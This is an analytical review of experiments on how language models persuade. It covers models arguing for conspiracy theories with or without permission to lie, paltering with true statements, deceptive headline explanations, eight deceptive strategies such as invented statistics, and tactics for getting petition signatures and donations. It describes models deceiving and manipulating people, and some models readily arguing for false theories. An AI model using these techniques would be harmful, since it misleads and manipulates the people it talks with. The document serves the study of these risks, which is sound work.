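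When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, its arguments were weaker, with about 64% of the Study 2 effect, or roughly 7.6 points. The January version of the paper describes a similar figure, 67%, as a reduction in effectiveness, but it must be the share that remained. A 67% reduction would leave about four points, and the refusals would bring the overall average down to little more than one point, but the average reported at the time was 4.83 points.

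These figures allow a rough estimate of how much each cause contributed:

| | Rise in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard GPT-4o with permission to lie | 11.9 |
| With the truthfulness instruction, if the model had always complied | 7.6 |
| If it had also refused 14.8% of the time, without affecting belief | 6.5 |
| Actual result, where refusals lowered belief | 4.55 |

Weaker arguments account for about 4.3 points of the loss and refusals for about 3.1. Most of the benefit of refusals came from the model arguing against the theory, which protected people better than silence would have.

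The division is only approximate because GPT-4o did not refuse at random. It may have refused mainly when there was little true material to support a theory. If so, the theories it argued for were the easier ones, and the 64% figure overstates how well it could have defended all the theories without lying.

To address part of this problem, the researchers generated the reply GPT-4o would have given if told to argue the other side, then kept only the theories for which it would have argued both ways. Among these, arguing for a theory moved people 3.2 points less than arguing against it (interval 0.2 to 6.1). The true side had an advantage even when the model would argue for the false one, but the interval almost reaches zero. Across all conversations the gap was 6.4 points, so about half of the true side's advantage in Study 3 depended on refusals.

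### How much of the effect came from lying

Study 3 is evidence that lies helped GPT-4o argue for false theories, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two sides, because each study had its own participants. For example, the average age in the groups ranged from 47 to 59.

If the people in Study 3 had just been harder to persuade in general, though, they should have resisted both kinds of argument. Between Studies 2 and 3, the effect of arguing for a theory fell by 7.4 points, while the effect of arguing against one fell by only 1.9. A difference between the samples could explain this only if the people in Study 3 were especially resistant to arguments for conspiracy theories. That is possible, but the truthfulness instruction is a much more likely cause.

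The instruction may also have changed more than the number of false claims. A model trying to be accurate about a doubtful theory might admit that there is no proof, use words such as "may" more often, or mention the official explanation. Any of these would make the argument less persuasive even if it contained the same claims. Giving up false claims may therefore account for only part of the 36% loss in effect when the model complied with the instruction to be truthful.

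The studies provide less evidence about how lying affects arguments against conspiracy theories. Permission to lie did not make GPT-4o significantly better at making these arguments, but in Study 2 it hardly used that permission. Its claims against the theories had an average accuracy of 89 when it was free to lie and 91 when it was not, so comparing the two conditions can't show whether lies help a true case.

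Study 1 offers a larger contrast, since the modified version of GPT-4o averaged only 79 when it argued against theories. It lowered belief by 12.1 points, compared with 10.98 for the truthful model in Study 3. That difference could easily be due to chance, since the January version of the paper gives an interval of roughly 9.0 to 13.5 points for the truthful model. Inventing evidence against a conspiracy theory might therefore add a point or two, or nothing. The studies also used different versions of the model, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

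### Misleading people with true claims

GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracy theories that were nearly all false after it was instructed to be truthful. It could do this without disobeying, because the instruction required it to argue for its assigned side even if the events in the theory had never happened, but without saying anything untrue. The obvious way to meet both requirements is to palter, which means to mislead people with true statements.

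One example is the claim that jet fuel does not burn hot enough to melt steel, which Costello, Pennycook and Rand discuss in *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, a Slovene article about their earlier debunking work. The claim is true, and people often cite it as proof that hijacked planes could not have brought down the World Trade Center. But steel doesn't have to melt for a building to fall. According to the American Institute of Steel Construction, burning jet fuel is hot enough to reduce steel's strength by more than half, which is easily enough for towers of that kind to collapse.

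A fact-checker who looked only at the first statement would have to rate it accurate. The false conclusion depends on the unstated assumption that a steel building can collapse only if its frame melts, which someone who knows little about engineering may make without noticing. No single sentence in the argument is false, but the argument omits the fact about steel's strength that would have prevented the mistake.

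A persuader could also mislead people by placing unrelated true statements next to each other. In 1962, American military leaders proposed staging attacks that the government could blame on Cuba, and civilian leaders rejected the plan. Someone who mentions the proposal just before discussing 9/11 invites the listener to conclude that the government carried out a similar plan in 2001, even though the proposal is not evidence that it did.

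These examples illustrate the technique and do not come from the conversations in Study 3. GPT-4o's claims were accurate but its conclusion was usually false, so Costello, Pelrine and colleagues infer that it was paltering. They describe the model as emphasising suggestive facts, leaving out context and arranging true claims to imply something false.

Their data from individual conversations are consistent with this. In the quarter of each study's conversations with the highest average accuracy, the model still raised belief when it argued for a theory, by 13.4 points in Study 1, 9.7 in Study 2 and 8.2 in Study 3. The Study 3 figure is close to the estimated 7.6 points for all the conversations in which the model complied. These results show that a model can raise belief in a conspiracy theory substantially without making many false claims. They do not measure the effect of accuracy, because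 accuracy was not randomly assigned.

Some of the remaining effect may not have been deceptive. A small minority of the theories were not clearly false, and there can be good evidence for theories like these. Even when a theory was false, a participant might have learned a real fact that slightly supports it and reasonably become a little less sceptical. An argument that uses such a fact is misleading if it withholds stronger evidence against the theory. The average change in belief cannot show how much of the effect came from reasonable updating and how much from misleading arguments.

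### Newer models

The first three studies tested only GPT-4o. In Study 4, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues used newer models with their normal safeguards and again gave them permission to lie. The models did not consistently change people's beliefs more when they argued for the true side, but only arguments against a theory had much influence on the mock social media posts participants wrote.

GPT-5.2 was the exception, because it almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory. The same model debunked conspiracy theories successfully in *Just the Facts*, so a developer can evidently make a model unwilling to argue for them while leaving it highly effective at debunking them.

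Other tests suggest that such consistent refusal is unusual. In early 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI published *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, which repeated the test by Kowal and colleagues with newer models. In that test, one language model tries to persuade another that plays a user. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 15–20% of the time when asked to argue for a conspiracy theory or for undermining human control over AI. The earlier models had hardly ever refused. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including some on far more dangerous subjects.

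OpenAI may have changed its training considerably between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The two tests also differed in their instructions, conspiracy theories and kind of user, any of which could affect how often a model refuses. A single refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond to a differently worded request.

Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all argued for the conspiracy theories in Study 4. Claude made a smaller share of false claims than the other two, yet it raised belief at least as much. This suggests that false claims were not the main source of the models' persuasive power, since we would otherwise expect Claude to have been the least persuasive.

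This comparison is only suggestive because the three models differ in much more than honesty. Claude may write more clearly, respond better to what people say, or choose more relevant evidence, and those strengths could have outweighed any persuasiveness it lost by making fewer false claims. The fact-checking method could also favour one model over another, because vague insinuations contain less that can be marked as false than invented precise figures do, even if both are equally misleading.

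Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested the truthfulness instruction only on GPT-4o, so its effect on these newer models is unknown. The instruction might protect people much less from a model that already relies mostly on true but misleading claims, because following it would reduce that model's persuasiveness less.

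## Deceptive advice and explanations compared with honest ones

Conspiracy theories are nearly always false, and few people know the evidence about them well, so results about them may not apply to other subjects. Researchers have also compared honest and deceptive messages about quiz questions, news headlines and less heated policy issues. The deceptive messages often changed more answers or opinions than the honest ones. However, in the quiz and headline experiments, the deceptive model argued for a different answer from the honest one. This makes the results harder to interpret, because honest advice can do little to improve the answers of people who are already right, while deceptive advice can make them much worse.

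### An early study of written arguments

In April 2024, Anthropic, which develops Claude, published one of the first comparisons, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. Its researchers had Claude models write arguments of about 250 words on 28 topics, such as content moderation and the ethics of space exploration. One prompt asked for a compelling case, another for a mix of rhetorical techniques, and a third for logical reasoning. A fourth let the model make up facts, statistics and sources. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument for it.

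Overall, the prompt that allowed invented facts produced the most persuasive arguments. Logical reasoning and evidence also worked better than rhetorical and emotional language, even when the evidence was inaccurate. But Anthropic mentioned this ranking only in discussing the study's limitations, and the best prompt varied by model. None of the other three prompts required accuracy, so the study compared a prompt that allowed invented facts with prompts that gave no instruction about them.

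The researchers also had Claude 2 argue against undisputed facts, such as the freezing point of water, and readers hardly changed their ratings. False arguments probably persuade only readers who don't already know the answer.

Later experiments with conversations suggest that lying matters less in general than it had seemed, though it still matters more in some cases. In the Levers study, an instruction to fabricate brought no clear gain, but the test was weak. In the conspiracy experiments, an instruction to be truthful mainly weakened arguments for the theories. Fabrication seems to help most when there is little true evidence for a conclusion.

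### Right and wrong answers in a paid quiz

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested advice that people had a financial reason to judge carefully. The paper first circulated under a different title, with Philipp Schoenegger as lead author. In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions covering trivia, illusions and forecasts. They earned more for correct answers.

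Some people took the quiz alone. The others chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned a bonus for steering them to an assigned answer. That answer was randomly chosen to be right or wrong, so every persuader gave both good and bad advice. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories.

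| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human persuaders | DeepSeek v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when alone | 70.2% | 70.2% | 75.3% |
| Correct answers after truthful persuasion | 82.4% | 78.0% | 83.6% |
| Correct answers after deceptive persuasion | 55.1% | 62.4% | 57.8% |
| Compliance with truthful persuasion | 88.6% | 85.1% | 91.9% |
| Compliance with deceptive persuasion | 45.7% | 35.4% | 34.7% |

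Compliance means choosing the answer the persuader argued for. DeepSeek's compliance figures cover only trivia and illusions, the two kinds of question that both experiments used. On those questions, human persuaders achieved 89.8% compliance when arguing for the right answer and 28.2% when arguing for the wrong one.

Claude was more persuasive than people by 10.3 percentage points when arguing for wrong answers and by 3.5 when arguing for right ones. DeepSeek had a statistically significant lead only for wrong answers. Human persuaders already achieved 85% compliance or more when they argued for the right answer, which left models little room to do better, so the results do not necessarily mean that models are especially good at deception.

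The same problem affects the comparison between truthful and deceptive persuasion. Claude's wrong advice lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, while its right advice raised it by 12.2. But people working alone got about 70% of the answers right, so there were far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. Claude's right advice reduced wrong answers by about 41% (12.2 ÷ 29.8), while its wrong advice reduced right answers by about 22% (15.1 ÷ 70.2).

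A third comparison uses odds, the number of right answers for every wrong one. People working alone had odds of about 2.4. Claude's right advice doubled this to 4.7, and its wrong advice roughly halved it to 1.2. Deception therefore had the larger effect in percentage points, honesty had the larger effect as a share of the possible change, and the two effects were nearly equal in odds. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the high starting accuracy may partly explain the larger effects of deception, and suggest using harder questions that people get right about half the time.

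The quiz questions had only two options, so following right advice was the same as answering correctly, and Claude's 88.6% compliance and 82.4% accuracy should match. They don't, perhaps because they cover somewhat different sets of answers. If compliance is the better measure, right advice raised accuracy by 18.4 points and wrong advice lowered it by 15.9, so right advice had the larger effect even in percentage points. The quiz shows that Claude could mislead people who were paid to be right, but not that misleading them was easier than helping them.

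### Losing trust over repeated questions

Deception became less effective as the quiz went on. Overall compliance with Claude started about 13 points above compliance with human persuaders and fell by about one point per question. Compliance with DeepSeek started about 7 points above and fell by 0.8 points per question. Human persuaders were as persuasive at the end as at the beginning.

Nearly all of the decline came from wrong advice. When Claude argued for a wrong answer, compliance fell by 1.58 points per question, or about 14 points between the first question and the tenth. When it argued for a right answer, compliance fell by 0.45 points per question, which could have been due to chance. DeepSeek showed a similar pattern.

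One explanation is that quiz takers caught the model giving bad advice and stopped trusting it. Liu and colleagues found that compliance dropped from 72.6% to 60.5% after people had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. These people may have been harder to persuade in general, but then compliance with human persuaders should also have dropped, and it hardly changed (60.0% to 59.1%).

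Repetitive writing could also have contributed. Another language model counted more repeated phrasing and rhetorical habits in the models' messages than in people's. But if repetition were the main cause, it should have weakened correct advice too.

The decline suggests that deception makes a model less persuasive when people deal with it repeatedly. The quiz may exaggerate this effect, because about half of the advice was wrong. A model that lied one time in ten and otherwise gave good advice would be much harder to catch.

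### Whether conviction explains the difference

Liu and colleagues propose that Claude persuaded people partly by sounding certain. It used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely" and fewer qualifiers such as "maybe". People often treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, but confidence can backfire once a listener discovers the speaker was wrong, which would fit the decline over the quiz.

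The evidence for this explanation is limited. In a statistical model that considered five features of the messages together, maximizers accounted for 1.4 points of Claude's lead of about 7.9 points over human persuaders. They were the only feature with a statistically clear contribution, but not necessarily the most important one. Message length had a larger estimated contribution of 4.8 points, though its interval ran from −1.4 to 10.9. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for people.

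The researchers also did not randomly assign how confident the messages sounded. DeepSeek used maximizers even more often than Claude but was less persuasive. In the debater study, models were more persuasive than people but used fewer emphatic words.

The analysis also combines right and wrong answers, so it addresses why Claude did better than people, not why deception might do better than honesty. Conviction could still matter more for deception, though the experiment didn't test this. A person arguing for an answer they know is wrong may sound hesitant, whereas a model can write a false sentence as confidently as a true one.

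### Explanations for true and false headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested how much more persuasive a false verdict is when it comes with a false explanation. They had 589 Americans rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system gave a verdict, which was deceptive about half the time, and participants could revise their rating. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

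One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation was that the organisation had said nothing about such an event, while the deceptive one described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh. One advantage of lying is that a liar can invent details of an event that never happened, whereas an honest speaker may only be able to point out that there is no record of it.

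The paper's regression results imply these average ratings after the feedback:

| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct verdict with honest explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong verdict | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong verdict with deceptive explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

The verdict affected belief more than the explanation did. Compared with a correct verdict, a wrong one raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. A deceptive explanation increased each of these changes by only 0.25 points. The larger decreases that the paper's text gives for true headlines, 1.72 for the verdict and 0.72 for the explanation, are interaction terms, which measure the difference between the effects on true and false headlines.

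People therefore changed their ratings substantially without seeing any evidence, probably because they assumed an AI system checking headlines would be right. People who trusted AI more were swayed more by wrong verdicts, but trust made no clear difference to the extra effect of an explanation.

Danry and colleagues also found that people revised their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The claim that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones is based on this comparison, which the researchers had not preregistered. It also has the same weakness as the quiz, because most people already leaned towards the truth.

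Their starting ratings can be estimated by working backwards. Honest explanations changed ratings of false headlines by an average of 0.39 points, to 1.61, and deceptive ones changed them by 0.68, to 2.64. If people nearly always moved towards the AI's verdict, they must have started at about 2.0 in both cases. The same calculation gives a starting point of about 3.25 for true headlines. (A supplementary table labels these changes as headlines and trivia, but the numbers match true and false headlines.)

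| | Room to move (points) | Actual change (points) | Share of the room used |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headline, honest explanation | 1.0 | 0.39 | 39% |
| False headline, deceptive explanation | 3.0 | 0.68 | 23% |
| True headline, honest explanation | 1.75 | 0.54 | 31% |
| True headline, deceptive explanation | 2.25 | 0.94 | 42% |

Deceptive explanations had more room to change beliefs. That could explain their whole advantage for false headlines, but at most part of it for true headlines, where they also produced a larger share of the possible change.

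The direction of the change could explain the rest. Someone who rates a true headline 4 has little reason to change that rating, which the slider already shows, if the AI agrees, but has a reason to reconsider if it disagrees. This would happen even if the deceptive explanation were no more persuasive than the honest one. A fairer test would compare people whose first ratings were equally far from the AI's verdict, such as someone at 2 who is correctly told that a headline is true and someone at 4 who is wrongly told that it is false. The regression did not adjust for starting ratings.

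The finding that explanations strengthen a wrong verdict avoids this problem because participants were randomly assigned to see explanations or not, but it may not apply beyond headlines. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports on 1,192 participants, about half of whom rated trivia. In its supplementary results, adding an explanation to a wrong verdict on trivia did not make the verdict significantly more persuasive.

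Some of the trivia may have been mislabeled. The earlier version gives "The black box in a plane is black" as an example of a true statement and counts an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. A few such mistakes would make the difference between honest and deceptive explanations less clear.

For false headlines, deceptive explanations were 0.35 points less effective when they were logically invalid, meaning that the verdict wouldn't follow even if the explanation were true. For true headlines, the difference could have been due to chance. At least some readers seem to have checked whether the explanation supported the verdict, which is easier than checking whether the explanation is true.

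### Which deceptive strategies worked

Comparing an honest and a deceptive argument for the same conclusion is the cleanest way to remove the problem of starting points. Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this with 602 participants in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* They analysed 3,360 arguments from Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models and grouped the deceptive techniques into eight strategies. They then had Claude Sonnet 4 write arguments using one strategy at a time, along with factual arguments for comparison.

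| Strategy | How it works | Clearly better than facts at changing opposing views? |
|---|---|---|
| Information manipulation | Invents facts or selects data misleadingly | Yes |
| Uncertainty exploitation | Keeps a claim vague and demands that others disprove it | Yes |
| Logical fallacies | Draws conclusions that the reasons don't support | No |
| Topic manipulation | Attacks opponents or distorts their position | No |
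| Emotional manipulation | Uses strong feelings to discourage critical thought | No |
| Appeal to social norms | Relies on majority opinion or tradition | No |
| Manipulative framing | Uses loaded words and metaphors | No |
| Authority misuse | Invents or misuses expert endorsements | No |

Each participant read ten arguments of 250 to 300 words, all using the same strategy. The researchers chose topics on which relatively many people had neutral views, such as self-driving cars, lab-grown meat and Mars missions. Half of the arguments supported the participant's existing view and half opposed it. Participants rated their agreement with a claim on a scale of 1 to 7 before and after reading.

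Yeo and colleagues therefore measured a change in attitude, although the abstract refers to "user perceptions". At the end, participants answered separate questions about whether they thought the AI was deceptive or trustworthy. The agreement ratings do not show whether participants believed the invented facts.

Only information manipulation and uncertainty exploitation changed attitudes significantly more than factual arguments did, and only when the argument opposed the participant's view. In those cases, information manipulation moved people in the intended direction 69.7% of the time, and uncertainty exploitation 57.3%. When the argument supported the participant's view, the rates were 35.2% and 28.2%.

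The gap between opposing and supporting arguments could again arise because one group had more room to change their views. The comparison with factual arguments avoids this problem because people who read those arguments faced the same topics and had similar room to change their views. This comparison is therefore better evidence for an advantage of deception than either the quiz or the headlines.

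The study by Yeo and colleagues is also a stronger test of invented evidence than the Levers experiment, because they wrote each prompt to produce a particular kind of deception. One example of information manipulation is the claim that imported drugs cause 78% more adverse events than domestic ones. Real statistics on many policy questions are less dramatic, so invented ones may persuade people because they look like unusually good evidence.

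The results for the other strategies fit this explanation. Invented expert endorsements were not clearly better than real facts, so fabrication alone was not enough. Emotional manipulation, framing and appeals to social norms weren't clearly better either. Arguments that combined information manipulation with emotional manipulation and framing did no better than the strongest single strategy. Since the length was fixed, the emotional language may have left less room for invented data.

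The success of uncertainty exploitation is harder to interpret. One example of the strategy is the question of whether the world has time to wait for a perfect era of electric cars before it bans petrol ones. Many people would call this an ordinary argument for acting early rather than a deception. The strategy may have persuaded participants partly by raising risks they had not considered, which would be a legitimate reason to change their minds.

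Each strategy had about 60 people per group and only 20 texts, two for each of the ten topics, with one supporting and one opposing the participant's view. The statistical analysis accounted for differences between participants but not between texts, so a few unusually good arguments could have made a strategy look stronger than it is. All of the texts came from one model.

### Who was easier to mislead

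In the experiment by Yeo and colleagues, people who said they knew less about a topic changed their views more when an argument opposed those views, especially if it used one of the two successful strategies. People who scored higher on the cognitive reflection test, which measures whether someone stops to question an intuitive but wrong answer, were harder to persuade with topic manipulation and framing. General trust in AI made no significant difference.

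In the headline experiment, however, Danry and colleagues found that cognitive reflection gave no significant protection, and people who called themselves knowledgeable believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. Both studies relied on people's own ratings of their knowledge, which can reflect overconfidence. Knowing about a policy debate may also help someone recognise a weak argument but not judge an unfamiliar news report.

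Yeo and colleagues also report that emotional manipulation and framing worked better on people who cared less about the topic. But their coefficients for this are positive, which, taken at face value, would mean that people who cared more were easier to persuade, because their negative coefficients for knowledge and reflection indicate resistance. This result is therefore best left aside.

Doubting a claim did not always stop people from being persuaded. In a small follow-up, ten participants thought aloud while reading the arguments. One dismissed a statistic as "too absurdly high" but still found the situation it described plausible. Another doubted the figures in an argument for banning petrol cars, yet moved from strong opposition to neutrality. The follow-up was too small to establish how invented evidence works, but it suggests that readers may reject a false number and still accept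 the conclusion it was meant to support.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Winner | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Permission to invent facts or one of three other prompts | Change in support for a claim | Permission to invent | The other prompts did not require accuracy |
| Liu and colleagues | Advice towards right or wrong answers | Quiz accuracy | Depends on the scale | People got 70–75% right without advice |
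| Danry and colleagues | Honest or deceptive explanations | Size of the change in belief | Deceptive explanations | Most people already leaned towards the truth |
| Yeo and colleagues | Facts or deceptive strategies for the same conclusion | Change in agreement | Two of eight deceptive strategies, against opposing views | Few texts per strategy, and invented evidence could be more dramatic than real evidence |

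## Which tactics move people to act

Nearly all the results so far come from people who rated a statement or chose an answer. Campaigns, charities and fraudsters usually want people to act, for example by signing something or giving money. Giving facts about an issue is among the best ways for a model to change attitudes, but in the largest test of real actions it was the least effective way to get people to sign a petition. Only some of the tactics that did better lend themselves to manipulation, and those had no clear advantage over the others.

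Attitudes and actions probably respond to different things. Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa's 2024 review, *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions*, treats beliefs as one influence on behaviour alongside social ones such as norms. Someone may think that factory farming is cruel and still never sign a petition against it, because nobody has asked her or because she doubts that one more name will matter. A persuader can remove either obstacle without changing her opinion of factory farming, or strengthen her opinion and leave both obstacles in place.

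According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, many studies asked people what they intended to do but few recorded what they did, and hypothetical intentions can be unreliable predictors of real actions. In one set of experiments the survey covers, messages tailored to people's psychological profiles sometimes raised the amount they were willing to pay or donate. These effects were smaller and less consistent than the effects on how persuasive people found the messages.

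### Signing real petitions

Two earlier experiments by five of the debater study's researchers compared attitudes and actions directly. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom, about 3,000 of whom took part in both. The experiments randomly assigned each participant a real petition from an organisation such as Save the Children, Liberty or the Woodland Trust. The petitions called for changes such as proportional representation in parliament, better treatment of pigs and an end to the ban on work for asylum seekers.

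Participants rated their support for the petition and the organisation on seven-point scales, talked with a model for two to ten turns, and rated both again. A window then opened in which they could sign the petition by entering their name and email address, which went to the petition's website. The comparison group could also sign the petition this way, after a conversation about a neutral subject such as recycling or antibiotics.

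The first experiment, in September 2025, had 8,000 participants, who could sign a petition, donate part of their payment for the study, and raise money for the organisation by repeatedly clicking a button. The clicking was tedious and raised three pence a click, up to £3. Some models had instructions to give information about the petition or the organisation, and others had a prompt drawn at random from a pool of 200.

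The second experiment, in March 2026, had 9,950 participants and compared eight strategies. Each strategy had about 1,000 participants, and the comparison group had about 2,000. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last column of this table shows how each strategy is classified under the working definition of manipulation, and does not come from the experiment.

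| Strategy | What the model had to do | How it could manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images of injustice | Exaggerate the suffering, or leave no room for second thoughts |
| Concrete planning | Help the person decide when, where and how to act | Treat signing as settled before the person has decided |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | Flatter someone it knows almost nothing about |
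| Escalating commitment | Win agreement to shared values, then to an intention, then to a pledge | Make refusal awkward by exploiting the wish to seem consistent |
| Anticipated regret | Ask the person to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | Create guilt out of proportion to what is at stake |
| Issue information | Give facts, evidence and expert findings about the issue | Invent facts or select them misleadingly |
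| Impact information | Show what individual actions achieve | Exaggerate what one signature can do |
| Combined | Use any, all or none of the strategies above | Any of the above |

Persuasive conversations with the models raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points and also increased donations. Part of the rise in signing may come simply from asking, because every persuading model was instructed to get the person to sign, while the comparison group talked about something else. The second experiment did not test a model that asked for a signature without using a strategy, so it cannot show how much any strategy added to a plain request.

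Issue information was among the best strategies for changing attitudes, in line with the Levers study, but it had the smallest estimated effect on signing. It raised the share who signed by 16.2 points, compared with 20.6 for escalating commitment, 21.2 for concrete planning and 23.7 for the combined strategy. Emotional activation and anticipated regret also had higher estimates than issue information.

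Most of these differences are small. With about 1,000 people per strategy, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 4.4 points between two equally good strategies. The 7.5-point gap between the combined strategy and issue information is too large to dismiss as chance, even with 28 pairs of strategies to compare. The gaps of 4.4 and 5.0 points between issue information and the commitment and planning strategies are borderline. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that facts about the issue are not the best way to get signatures, but little evidence of which other strategy is best.

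### Why attitudes and signatures diverged

The versions of the persuader that changed attitudes more did not reliably get more signatures. The correlations between effects on attitudes and effects on signing were 0.05 and 0.18, both close to zero. Versions that left people feeling they had learned more changed attitudes more but did not increase signing more. Hackenburg and colleagues later cited these results as a reason for the debater study to test a real action as well as attitudes.

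A person's attitude can still predict what she does even when, across versions of a persuader, effects on attitudes and effects on actions are only weakly correlated. For example, supporters of a petition may be far more likely to sign it than opponents, yet a conversation that raises support by half a point more than another may bring in no extra signatures.

The correlations also do not establish that the true relationship is zero, because they compare averages for a limited number of experimental conditions. A correlation of 0.18 calculated from eight averages, one for each strategy, would have a 95% interval of about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be strong in either direction. The strategies also had similar effects on signing, so much of the variation between them is due to chance, which weakens the correlation. The low ranking of issue information is more informative because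 it does not depend on fitting a line through a few points.

The rise in signing came mostly from people who already agreed with the petition, which likely explains why the results for signing and attitude diverged. Someone who starts at seven on a seven-point scale cannot register any increase in support, but she can still sign.

Suppose 40 of 100 people already strongly support a petition to protect trees, and the other 60 rate it three out of seven. One model presents facts about woodland and moves those 60 from three to four. Average support rises by 0.6 points, but the 60 are still lukewarm and none of them signs. Another model asks the 40 supporters to sign now and explains how, and 20 more of them do, though nobody's opinion has changed.

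If this explanation is right, the experiment measured how well models get supporters to act more than how well they change people's minds. That limits what it can show about manipulation, because the greatest worry is that models will get people to act against their own judgement, rather than help them do what they already favour. The models also always argued for the charity's side. Getting someone to sign a petition he disagrees with might depend much more on changing his mind first, in which case facts could again be more effective.

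### Which of the tactics are manipulative

Concrete planning is the clearest example of a tactic that can change behaviour without manipulation, because helping someone do what she has already decided to do neither deceives her nor bypasses her reasoning. Psychologists call these plans implementation intentions, and they usually take an if-then form, such as "If I finish lunch early, I will ring the surgery." *If-then planning* (2020) reviews nearly 30 years of research on them as a strategy of self-regulation, a way for people to carry out their own goals.

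Planning can still be used unfairly. For example, a salesman might ask a customer which day would suit for delivery before the customer has agreed to buy, to skip the decision to buy. The petition experiment doesn't distinguish this from honest help, because the models used the same strategy with supporters and undecided people.

It was also an odd test of planning, because plans help most when people have to remember to act later, and this petition opened moments after the conversation. The strategy may have worked because it kept the conversation on signing, rather than because anyone needed a plan.

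Escalating commitment is more suspect. It resembles the foot-in-the-door technique, in which agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a larger one. A model's questions might progress from whether children deserve a decent start in life, to whether the person would like to help, to whether she will sign a petition. If signing follows from the values she has expressed, the model is pointing out an implication she can accept or reject. But if it chose the early questions because nobody could say no to them, and relies on her embarrassment at backing out, it is exploiting her wish to appear consistent.

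The two emotional strategies can also be used honestly or manipulatively. A description of how sows live in narrow crates can rightly arouse outrage, but it is manipulative if the model invents details or uses the outrage to keep people from thinking further. An appeal to anticipated regret can remind people of something they care about, or it can make them feel guilty about an outcome that their signature would hardly affect.

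These judgements depend on what the model said in each conversation, so we can't make them from a strategy's name alone. But if manipulation worked much better than honest persuasion, we might expect the strategies that lend themselves to it to have larger effects. Escalating commitment did about as well as planning (20.6 and 21.2 points), and the researchers describe the differences among all eight strategies as small.

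However, none of the eight provides a fully honest baseline. All the persuading models were told not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, so by Akbulut and colleagues' standard even the planning and information strategies fall short of rational persuasion. A model that openly said "I would like you to sign this petition" might have done worse, or just as well. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs, but nobody has tested this with petitions.

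### Facts about what a donation achieves

Facts can move people to act, despite the poor result for issue information. In the last experiment of the debater study, a model whose only assigned strategy was to give facts raised much more money for charity than professional fundraisers did. The facts were about what a donation achieves, and the researchers chose them because impact information had worked well for petitions. Telling people what 50 pence buys gives them a reason to donate it, rather than just a reason to care about a problem like rising child poverty.

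Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm, and chose a charity the firm knew well, Save the Children. AppcoUK had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Canvassers from the same firm had previously moved policy attitudes by 6.9 points, about half as much as models did.

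In the donation experiment, 2,888 people had a text conversation with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6, or, in the comparison group, with a model that discussed a neutral subject. Each participant then received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children.

| | Canvassers | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra donation compared with the neutral conversation | 6.6p | 21.3p |
| 95% interval | 1.5p to 11.6p | 16.6p to 26.0p |

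The model therefore raised 14.7 pence more per person than the canvassers (interval 11.3 to 18.1), or 14.7 percentage points of the bonus. It raised more because the share of people who donated was 6.0 percentage points higher and donors gave about 13 pence more.

The paper describes the model as more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but this ratio is much less certain than the difference in pence. The ratio depends on the canvassers' effect, which was measured against a comparison group of only 341 people and could have been as small as 1.5 pence or as large as 11.6. The difference in pence compares the model with the canvassers directly, so it does not depend on that group.

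The experiment compares a model with people, so it doesn't show whether facts or emotional appeals work better. No version of the model had instructions to arouse pity or guilt, and one that did might have raised more money or less. The canvassers also differed from the model in far more than their tactics. They had to type each message, whereas canvassers normally talk to people in person.

It is also unclear whether the facts produced the result. Afterwards, participants rated their partner on seven tactics, the same ones as in the petition experiment except for the combined strategy. They rated the model higher than the canvassers on all seven, including emotional activation. The gaps were largest for planning (15.0 points) and escalating commitment (12.6 points). The gap for impact information, the only tactic the model had been told to use, was 10.3 points.

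The model may have drifted into other tactics as the conversation went on. Or people who had just given away more money may have rated everything about their partner more highly, a possibility Hackenburg and colleagues raise. To tell these explanations apart, raters would have to count how often the model asked for a pledge or appealed to the donor's feelings, rather than fact-check its messages.

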